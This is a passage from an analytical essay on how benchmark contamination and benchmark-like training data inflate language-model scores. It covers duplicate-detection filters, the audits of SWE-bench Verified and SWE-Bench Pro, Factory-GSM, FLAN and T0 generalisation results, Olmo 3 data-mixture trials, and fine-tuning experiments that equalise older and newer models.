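GPT-4's filter, the best single one, looks for shared strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model reports and found that only Gemini 2.5's mentions filtering by meaning, without giving details. They trained two small classifiers that do much better, catching 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP ones when tested against the AI judge's labels. A developer who used such a filter strictly would also throw out a good deal of ordinary programming instruction along with the rewritten tests.

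### How far the gains carry

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a second benchmark meant to be related to the first. One of the three, MuSR, tests reasoning about long stories, and they used only its murder mysteries. A semantic duplicate of a mystery was a new story built on the same underlying clues.

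| Benchmark and training data | Score before | Practised half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
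| MBPP, rewrites | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on mysteries with rewrites in its training data, and just as much on the rest. Holding out half the benchmark would therefore not have exposed the problem. For the held-out half, the training data was in effect benchmark-like data, since it contained rewrites only of other questions.

Scores on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, barely changed, which is the pattern the researchers call shallow generalisation. In terms of the sum ΔS = g + b, nearly all of the gain on MuSR would be b. But TrueDetective's mysteries are so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, where guessing gives about 24%, so a model could get quite a bit better at mysteries without its score rising much. The control for ZebraLogic is also weak, because it consists of school science questions rather than logic puzzles. About half of ZebraLogic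 was already in the model's training data, so many of its "unseen" puzzles were not really unseen.

MBPP had the best control of the three benchmarks. Its control, HumanEval, also tests short Python functions, and the model was already solving more than half of it. Training on rewrites of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the true gain may be smaller, but this looks like a real improvement in programming. Training on exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the practised problems but by almost nothing on the others. So most of the evidence for shallow generalisation comes from the benchmark with the least informative control.

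Some of the MuSR gain also came from the teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR and wrote step-by-step reasoning for the fine-tuning examples. With the weaker GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, the score reached about 82 instead of 87. The topic of the training data mattered less. Fine-tuning on the training texts most similar to MuSR, none of which were duplicates, left the score between 65 and 69.

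A developer who picks up duplicates by accident will have far fewer of them in the training mixture, so the researchers also tried a rate they considered natural. In the MBPP search, 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or about 4 items in 10,000 for each test problem. To match that rate, they mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, then trained three base models on the data for ten passes. The table gives scores on the other 125 mysteries.

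| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse, falling from 57.4 after five passes to 51.0 after ten. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference for Olmo, but the two Qwen models already showed a clear gain.

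I doubt these numbers show how much accidental contamination affects a typical benchmark. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, while the search found no duplicates for MuSR. Because the experiment duplicated 125 mysteries at once, MuSR stories made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. That share is plausible for a benchmark that many people imitate, but far too high for an obscure one.

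### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Benchmarks made from public code are especially likely to end up in training data, because the answers are on the internet before the benchmark exists. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying that many of the tests were faulty and that models had memorized some of the fixes.

For the first, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

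- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the problem never mentioned. One hidden test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem describes a single bug in a SymPy function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

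For the second complaint, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details they had not been given. OpenAI published one striking example from each model. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced the bug report and the exact fix. GPT-5.2, given one line of a bug report, produced the correct change, including a check on the password that wasn't mentioned in that line. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, but the comment was in the Astropy library until the fix deleted it, so Opus may have known only the old code.

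These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recall.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that advice. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews followed. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

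On this count, Pro looked worse than Verified, the benchmark it replaced, though OpenAI had examined only about the hardest quarter of Verified. The Pro audit covers faulty tasks and gives no figures on recall. The faults can lower or raise scores, because overly strict tests reject good solutions and some tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix.

The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With about 30% of the tasks broken, a model that solved every sound task would get about 70%, so the top model must have passed many broken ones. Lax tests can explain only some of those passes. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if the top model passed every sound task and every task with lax tests, roughly 30 of its passes would still be on tasks with unstated or misleading requirements.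 The model may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered the solutions from its training data.

Developers have acknowledged possible memorisation in footnotes, two of which Ganhotra (2026) cites in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to its SWE-Bench Pro score saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it noted that its screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, adds that Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline numbers. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with this kind of information, including the results of any audit and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

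### Does recall explain the rising scores?

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time", but its examples of models recalling fixes don't establish this. A model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI's claim is also about the rise in scores, so it would hold only if newer models benefited more from recall than older ones did.

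OpenAI's best evidence of contamination is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One of them needed an `edit_only` parameter, which the problem didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Training on the real fix helps more when tests are faulty, because the model can then meet requirements that the problem doesn't state.

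Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Exposure could explain all of that gain, but only if earlier models had solved few of the 31. It can't explain most of the earlier rise to 75%, and OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress early on.

Other researchers have tried to measure how much of the score depends on memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each bug report to a model piece by piece and check whether it supplied details it hadn't been shown. Every model they tested gave some sign of recall on more than 65% of the problems. However, naming the right file was enough to count, and a model that knows Django well can often guess the file. In an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification*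 (2026), models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench problems and up to 53% of the time on problems from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also found recall of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of the problems, which is stronger evidence of memorization.

Their system then reworded the bug reports, renamed everything specific to the project (so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered functions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower scores on problems written after the models' release, so they don't seem to make the work harder in themselves.

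This is good evidence that the models rely on familiarity, but it could be familiarity with the benchmark or with the software. Knowing Django helps anyone who works on it. Chen and colleagues found that renaming hurt performance more than any other single change, which fits either explanation. The models may also have known the projects behind the newer problems less well, and so had less of this advantage to lose.

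*BenchChecker* (2026) took a simpler approach and dropped the problems its detector marked as contaminated. The ten best submissions on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their scores. A loss of that size would lower a score of 75 to about 66. On problems that take an engineer one to four hours, all ten lost more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter problems. Memorization seems to matter most on hard problems, which also separate the best models. On Multi-SWE-bench, a version covering several programming languages, scores fell by up to 55.9%.

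By these estimates, models with high scores on SWE-bench Verified would keep most of their points without memorization. The last few points are much more doubtful, because many of the problems remaining near the top of the scale had faulty tests, and recalling the original fix was one of the few ways to pass them.

To determine how much of the gain came from exposure, someone would have to measure how well older and newer models recall the same problems, then compare that with which problems each model solved. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders can't yet check its audits this way.

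## Does adding benchmark-like data to a general mixture help elsewhere?

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still fill part of the mixture with new questions in the same style. These questions may teach the skill behind the benchmark, in which case scores on other tests of that skill should also rise, or they may teach habits that help only on that benchmark. In the experiments with rewritten test questions, training on MBPP rewrites improved results on another programming benchmark, but training on MuSR mysteries did not improve results on other mysteries.

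### The Inflation Score and Factory-GSM

*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* makes the most direct case that such data does not help elsewhere. Its researchers added synthetic benchmark-like data to the training of models of several sizes and compared the effect with that of adding the test set itself. They measured the effect with an Inflation Score, which is the amount by which the added data widens the gap between the benchmark and a matched held-out test:

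I = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark, and H is accuracy on the held-out test. The subscript 1 marks the model trained with the added data, and 0 marks the model trained without it. Subtracting the second gap removes any initial difference in difficulty between the two tests. The numbers below are invented.

| Added data | Benchmark | Held-out test | Gap | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
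| None | 50 | 48 | 2 | |
| Data set X | 70 | 60 | 10 | 8 |
| Data set Y | 58 | 48 | 10 | 8 |

X and Y have the same Inflation Score, but X raised the held-out result by 12 points and Y didn't raise it at all. In ΔS = g + b, the Inflation Score equals b and doesn't measure g. A high score therefore shows that the benchmark overstates the improvement, but not whether the data helped elsewhere, which has to be judged from H alone.

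The researchers found that training on benchmark-like synthetic data can inflate scores as much as training on the test questions, even though the synthetic data contains no copies of those questions for a decontamination filter to find.

They also wrote Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting. For example, a problem about sharing Beth's cookies might become one about dividing four crates of two dozen bolts each equally among 16 machines. A model that has learned to multiply and then divide should solve both versions. The models trained on benchmark-like data did much worse on Factory-GSM than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly learned shortcuts tied to GSM8K's usual settings and wording. This evidence would be weaker if models trained without the added data showed a similar drop, since factory problems may be harder for any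 model whose training data contains more about cookies than about factories.

Filters that compare texts by meaning were poor at spotting the data responsible. Comparing gradients, the changes each text would make to the model's parameters in training, worked better, though imperfectly. Texts with similar gradients teach the model similar things, even if their wording differs. The researchers also audited 46 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and saw similar patterns, but they couldn't establish the cause from the audit because outsiders don't know what most open-weight models trained on.

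*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports comparable losses on programming tasks. The researchers tested two recent models on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and then on MaxxBench, a version of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code and hidden tests updated to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. The comparison can't show how much, because it doesn't include a model known never to have trained on similar tasks.

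Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, looked inside models for harm from narrow training data. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on about 1.2 trillion tokens each. In one run, the first half of training used a random tenth of the usual data, repeated ten times. In another, a language model first rewrote the data for that half into more common words and more standard forms, which included converting programs in several languages into one language. Both runs used the normal, varied data for the second half.

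The researchers then computed a statistic, α, for each weight matrix (a table of parameters inside the model). It describes whether the matrix's strength is spread over many directions or concentrated in a few. The researchers associate values between 2 and 6 with healthy training. At the end, 78.6% of the matrices were in that range for the ordinary model, 81.3% after the repetition and 77.2% after the simplification. Zou and colleagues conclude that a model recovers from repeated data but keeps a trace of data that has lost its variety.

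This is weak evidence about benchmark-like data. Neither run contained any; the researchers used repetition and simplification as stand-ins. The lasting difference was 1.4 percentage points, whereas changing only the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each training update is, moved the figure to 61.2%. A statistic about parameters also doesn't show how well a model does on other tasks.

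### Replacing web text at equal compute

Ettinger and colleagues tested this question more directly while developing Olmo 3, because they held the amount of training fixed. To evaluate a data source, they usually took a partly trained model and trained it further on 5 billion tokens from that source and 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with the same model trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text.

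One source, Reddit-to-Flashcards, was benchmark-like in format because GPT-4o mini had turned posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. Another was synthetic reasoning data for mathematics and programming, with exercises such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the problem. The trial of the reasoning data used 5 billion tokens in total. The table shows the change in score compared with web text alone.

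| Test | Multiple-choice flashcards | Synthetic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | +3.2 | −1.5 |
| ARC (school science multiple choice) | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| GenQA (answers in the model's own words) | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | −1.2 | +8.4 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | −1.6 | +7.3 |
| HumanEval | −1.5 | +11.6 |

The flashcards helped on the tests that share their format and slightly hurt most of the others, although another programming test rose by 1.6 points. The open questions in GenQA didn't benefit, but that doesn't clearly show whether the flashcards mainly taught academic facts, because much of GenQA is reading comprehension, where the facts are in the passage. The small losses are also uncertain. The 1.2-point loss on GSM8K could easily be chance, since the test has only 1,319 problems.

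DeepSeek had seen the same pattern in 2024. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised its model's scores on multiple-choice tests by more than 10 points but did not change its score on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. DeepSeek left such questions out of its released model's training data because it believed they would fit the model to benchmarks without making it more intelligent.

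The reasoning data helped more broadly. It improved mathematics and programming results on tests with quite different formats, so learning to answer in one format can't explain the gains. It did not help with academic knowledge, and it replaced web text from which the model might have learned some.

The amount of benchmark-like data in the mixture also matters. Ettinger and colleagues tried two variants of their 100-billion-token mid-training mixture. One replaced the mathematics, code and reasoning data with more web text, question-and-answer data and instructions. The other replaced the question-and-answer data and instructions with more mathematics, code and reasoning data.

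| Mixture | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | GenQA | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| No question-and-answer data or instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Question-and-answer data and instructions made up about 20% of the final mixture. Removing them lowered scores by 7 to 8 points on GenQA and on multiple-choice tests outside science. Raising their share above 20% barely improved those scores, and mathematics scores fell by 30 points. By contrast, a larger share of mathematics and code data still added 3 to 4 points.

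In another pair of full-length runs, the team compared a mixture containing instructions and worked reasoning with one that had neither, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The first mixture scored higher in every category. Mathematics rose from 43.1 to 48.7, GenQA from 66.7 to 68.1, and science multiple choice from 63.6 to 64.9. By the definition used here, the instruction and reasoning data complement the rest of the training.

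However, the team ran this comparison before decontaminating the mixture. One of the instruction sources was Flan, which researchers built by putting benchmark questions into templates. The team later found that Flan was among the most contaminated sources. Some contaminated sources contained whole validation or test sets. Removing the contamination from the final mixture substantially lowered scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading comprehension tests. GenQA includes both tests, so some of the gain on GenQA may have come from leaked questions.

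### Training on many benchmarks at once

Flan goes back to an experiment that remains one of the best arguments for the other side. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing benchmark data sets and wrote ten templates for each, most of them plain instructions such as a request to translate a sentence. They sorted the data sets into 12 groups by task type, then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all but one group and tested it on the group they had left out.

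For example, the model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was fine-tuned on translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, but not on inference or paraphrasing. The fine-tuned models, called FLAN, did substantially better than the original on most of the task types left out of their fine-tuning. They also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets when neither model was given solved examples in the prompt.

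The fine-tuning used about 250 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each), roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used in pretraining. Few other uses of so little compute seem likely to have improved so many tasks the model had not been trained on.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got a similar result with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. They left out four types of task and trained on the rest, using instructions that 36 volunteers had written in deliberately varied styles. T0 improved on all 11 data sets left out, and matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of them.

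More varied training data helped in both experiments. As Wei and colleagues increased the number of task groups in training from one to seven, the average score on three groups left out of training kept rising with no sign of levelling off, although adding sentiment analysis contributed little. When Sanh and colleagues went from 39 training data sets to 49 and then 55, the typical score rose each time on all five data sets still left out. The Apple experiments on document selection fit this pattern, since selecting for 39 benchmarks improved scores on tests outside that set, while selecting for ten did not.

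These results are consistent with the ones on GSM8K. Adding thousands of word problems in one style gives a model many chances to learn patterns specific to that style. Patterns that work for translation fail on summarisation, so a model trained on dozens of unrelated benchmarks gains more from learning what the tasks have in common.

The FLAN tasks had mostly their instructions in common. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same tasks without instructions, giving it only inputs and outputs, it did much worse on the task types left out of the fine-tuning. FLAN's fine-tuning improved results on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Many of these tests ask the model to complete a sentence, which a model trained to predict text can already do without instructions.

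The 2021 gains therefore came largely from teaching a model to do what it is asked. That is a general ability, and people rely on it whenever they use a chatbot. But today's models already learn to follow instructions in post-training, and often earlier, so adding another benchmark to the mixture will not repeat the gain.

### Does the data have to resemble the benchmark?

Mathematics offers a closer look at how much of the benefit depends on resemblance. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, compared ways of generating practice problems. Most of the methods started from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. One language model wrote new problems, another wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on the result. They then tested it on those two benchmarks and on three others:

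- GSMPlus, which alters the numbers, operations or wording of GSM8K questions
- CollegeMath, with exercises from university textbooks
- OlympiadBench, with competition problems

| Version of DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | GSMPlus | MATH | CollegeMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tuned version | 82.9 | 70.1 | 51.7 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| New problems in the style of the examples | 81.9 | 70.1 | 57.2 | 37.2 | 23.1 |
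| Harder versions of the examples | 85.3 | 75.9 | 61.0 | 39.4 | 25.2 |
| Problems not built directly on the examples | 79.0 | 68.6 | 57.5 | 40.5 | 23.6 |

DeepSeek's tuned version is a fairer baseline than the original base model, which scored only 5.3 on OlympiadBench. The base model also scored 64.2 on GSM8K but 22.6 on GSMPlus, whose slightly altered versions of the GSM8K questions can hardly be that much harder. Its low scores were probably due in part to not answering in the expected form. The tuned version didn't have this problem, and the synthetic data still raised the OlympiadBench score by 9 to 11 points.

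These results give a rough Inflation Score, with GSMPlus as the held-out test. The gap between GSM8K and GSMPlus is 12.8 points for DeepSeek's version and 11.8 with new problems in the style of the examples, so the Inflation Score is −1.0. With harder versions of the examples, the score is −3.4. Benchmark-like data did not inflate GSM8K scores here, whereas the Factory-GSM experiments found that it did.

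The two results may still be compatible. GSMPlus is harder than GSM8K, so it isn't a matched test. DeepSeek may have tuned its own version on similar problems, which would hide inflation that was already there. The synthetic data also drew on two benchmarks, one of which covers much more mathematics than school arithmetic.

The last row of the table suggests that resemblance to the benchmarks was not the main source of the gains. Training on problems that the generator did not build directly on benchmark examples gave the best CollegeMath score. Compared with training on problems in the benchmarks' style, it gave about the same OlympiadBench score and a GSM8K score 3 points lower. All the methods used solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores 83.6 on MATH, far above the model being trained. The trained model probably learned more from imitating a stronger model's solutions than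 from the style of the questions.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) supports this with a different kind of evidence. Fine-tuning models on synthetic text generated by a Qwen model raised their GSM8K scores, and the researchers suspected that some of the text happened to resemble GSM8K. To check, they trained one model on the items with some similarity to GSM8K questions and another on the items with no measurable similarity. The two models improved almost identically, so data of this kind can evidently raise a mathematics score without teaching anything about the benchmark, perhaps by making the model better at using what it already knows.

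Models trained on broad data can also do well on benchmarks the data does not target. *DESIGNER* (2025) describes practice questions from many academic subjects, only about 10% of them mathematical. Models trained on these questions scored 95.6% on GSM8K, the same as Alibaba's official Qwen3-8B. The match is weak evidence because GSM8K is nearly solved at that level. On a harder mathematics test, the models did slightly worse than Alibaba's. In *ReSyn* (2026), reinforcement learning on varied synthetic puzzles raised scores on AIME competition problems by a relative 40%, although the puzzles had little in common with those problems.

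The Olmo 3 trials show what a developer gives up by choosing data for its resemblance to one benchmark. The first source in the table below contains 100 new problems for each of the 7,500 in MATH's training set. The developers built the second to improve mathematics in general, but judged it by GSM8K. The third is mathematical web text rewritten by a language model. Each gain is measured from the model's score before the trial, so part of it came from the web text that made up the other half of the mix.

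| Data source | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| New problems modelled on MATH | +13.2 | +13.9 |
| Mathematics data judged by GSM8K | +10.4 | +38.2 |
| Rewritten mathematical web text | +18.5 | +27.4 |

The data judged by GSM8K did best on GSM8K and worst on MATH. The problems modelled on MATH also helped on GSM8K, so some of the mathematics learned from them carries over. Rewritten web text led to better results on MATH than those problems did, but there were 5.6 billion tokens of it compared with 1.1 billion tokens of problems. Web text is also easier to get in large amounts than good new problems. A developer with plenty of room in the mixture might do better on both benchmarks by rewriting ordinary mathematical text than by imitating either benchmark.

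### Small models and large ones

Benchmark-like data seems more likely to hurt small models than large ones on other tasks. When Wei and colleagues repeated the FLAN experiment at five model sizes, fine-tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on task types left out of training, but hurt the models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks used all the capacity of the small models, while the large ones had some left.

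Sanh and colleagues saw gains on new tasks even with a 3-billion-parameter version of T0, which complicates this account. They point to two differences: their model had first learned to fill in missing words, which they consider a more effective start than predicting the next word, and their instructions were more varied. Better pretraining or more varied data may therefore let a small model benefit as a large one does.

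Meta added the training sets of GSM8K and MATH to Llama 3's data during annealing, the last phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to zero. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results on those two benchmarks but hardly helped the 405-billion-parameter model. The explanation in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is that the large model already reasons well and learns enough from the examples in the prompt, so it doesn't need practice on the same kind of problem. A simpler explanation for GSM8K is that a strong model has few points left to gain there.

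Meta reports the effect only on GSM8K and MATH, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 8-billion-parameter model improved at anything else. It does suggest that benchmark-like data affects a frontier model's score less than a small model's. Meta left the benchmarks' training sets out of the released models' training data so that the scores would measure how well the models handle tasks they weren't trained on.

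This difference creates a risk for developers who choose data by testing it on small models. Meta judged small data sets by training a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new data. GSM8K's training set would look excellent on such a test, and a developer who relied on that result would include it in the flagship model's mixture, where it might do nothing.

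### Learning a format or learning a skill

Many of these disagreements are about what a benchmark-like example teaches. It shows the model how to answer in the expected form, and it may also teach the ability being tested. Form alone can change a score substantially. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on instruction data with markers for the turns of a conversation, and it scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.4 when trained on the same data without the markers. The model could presumably still do arithmetic, but it had started putting the markers in its answers, and the grader could no longer parse them.

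Sanh and colleagues found a similar effect without retraining. T0 scored 33.7% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description. When they removed the instructions from the prompt and had the model continue the text, it scored 57.9%.

A wrong format can even cancel the benefit of leaked test questions. The Olmo 3 team found that all of GSM8K had leaked into its mid-training data, yet the model trained on the cleaned data did better on GSM8K than the one trained on the leaked questions. Marin's developers, who also build an open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked copies and the test.

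Multiple choice is the clearest case of a format that models have to learn. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, notes that another small model, SmolLM2, began to beat random guessing on multiple-choice MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens of training. The Gamayun team also compared released models before and after instruction tuning. Lightly pretrained models improved a lot at multiple choice, while those trained on more than 10 trillion tokens hardly improved, because they had already learned the format.

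*LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) tried to separate format from subject matter by training a small model on synthetic questions in the style of ARC's easy science section and testing it on MMLU. That model scored 37.9%, and one trained on MMLU-style questions scored 39.3%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that their method teaches subject matter as well as format. But the difference is only 1.4 points, and both models scored at least 12 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could learn most of what it needed for MMLU from another benchmark's style of questions.

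Format can't explain everything, though. *It's All Training* (2026) compares 600-million-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining data. Two were pretrained on Wikipedia or educational documents, and neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions before post-training. A third was pretrained on SYNTH, a synthetic collection of questions, reasoning and answers. Post-training taught the first two the format, but they still trailed the third by 16 to 17 points on multiple choice and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended tasks, where knowing how to pick an option doesn't help.

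The same researchers then removed the worked reasoning from SYNTH and kept the questions and answers. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same (41.8% compared with 42.2%), while accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. A developer who looked only at multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no benefit from keeping the reasoning.

Frontier models already know the common answer formats when a developer adds benchmark-like data late in training, so they have little to gain from learning format. If the data still raises their scores, it is either improving the skill or teaching narrower habits like those Factory-GSM exposed in smaller models. A developer can tell which by changing the setting of the questions and by testing the same skill in a format the added data did not use.

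## Are newer models better, or better prepared for the test?

If practice with a format can raise a score, one model may beat another only because its developer gave it more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined whether this explains why newer open models outscore older ones. They split 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before November 2023 and those from after. Around then, developers began to describe practices that amount to training on the test task. For example, Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of its Qwen models, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 by trying different mixtures and checking benchmark scores.

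The researchers fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K. An older model's accuracy stays at r until the logarithm of its compute reaches c, then rises by α for each further unit of log compute. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The term ε is random noise.

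The equation predicts that a newer model will score about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than an older model trained with the same compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. The data for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and the data for GSM8K was about 600,000 examples of mathematical problem solving. Afterwards, θ was −0.5 points on MMLU and also close to zero on GSM8K. Older models had improved a lot, some from the level of guessing, while newer models had gained little.

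Three passes over the mathematics data come to about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens on which Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A developer could therefore close a 19-point gap on GSM8K with almost no extra compute.

The result held up in several checks. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference, and 36 instruction-tuned and chat models showed the same pattern with a smaller initial gap. Even when the researchers searched for the best learning rate for the newer models only, those models led by just 0.5 points on MMLU after fine-tuning. The researchers also recreated the original gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the untouched versions. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the gap.

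The estimate for GSM8K is less precise than the one for MMLU. In a related analysis, the standard error was 3.2 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MMLU. The newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was 0.0 points, but the analysis could have missed a real difference of several points.

### Knowledge, format and mathematics

On MMLU, most of the newer models' advantage seems to have been skill at multiple choice. In the usual version of the test, the model sees four options and picks a letter. In a "cloze" version, the model sees only the question, and the grader checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on the cloze version of MMLU, so they probably didn't know more than older models trained with the same compute.

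The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. Newer models had no significant lead on either ARC or HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze method. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorisation of test questions can't easily explain a lead that depends on the format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used five benchmarks that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had chosen for a new leaderboard partly because it thought contamination was unlikely. They tested the models they had already fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions or mathematics.

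| Benchmark | Part of the newer models' lead removed | Lead left, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | nearly all | 0.2 or less |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | nearly all | 0.2 or less |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 40% | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 33% | more than 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 2.4 |

The remaining leads on MATH and MMLU-Pro were statistically significant. The researchers suspect that their practice data didn't match these tests well enough. For example, MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, and most of the practice questions had four. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options reduced the remaining lead to 1.6 points, which was not significant. But newer models may also be slightly better at these harder tests for reasons other than preparation.

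Equal scores after fine-tuning mean something different on GSM8K than on MMLU, because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics examples presumably learns some mathematics along with the format. The equal scores show that practice could reproduce the newer models' lead with little compute, but the newer models may still have been better at arithmetic when their developers released them. Separating g from b still requires a held-out test such as Factory-GSM, because equal fine-tuning doesn't distinguish them.

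Giving models the same fine-tuning equalizes their preparation only if the fine-tuning continues until more of it stops helping. Otherwise, the models that started with more preparation would stay ahead. The older models did catch up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that they received enough fine-tuning for those benchmarks.

### How much progress was left

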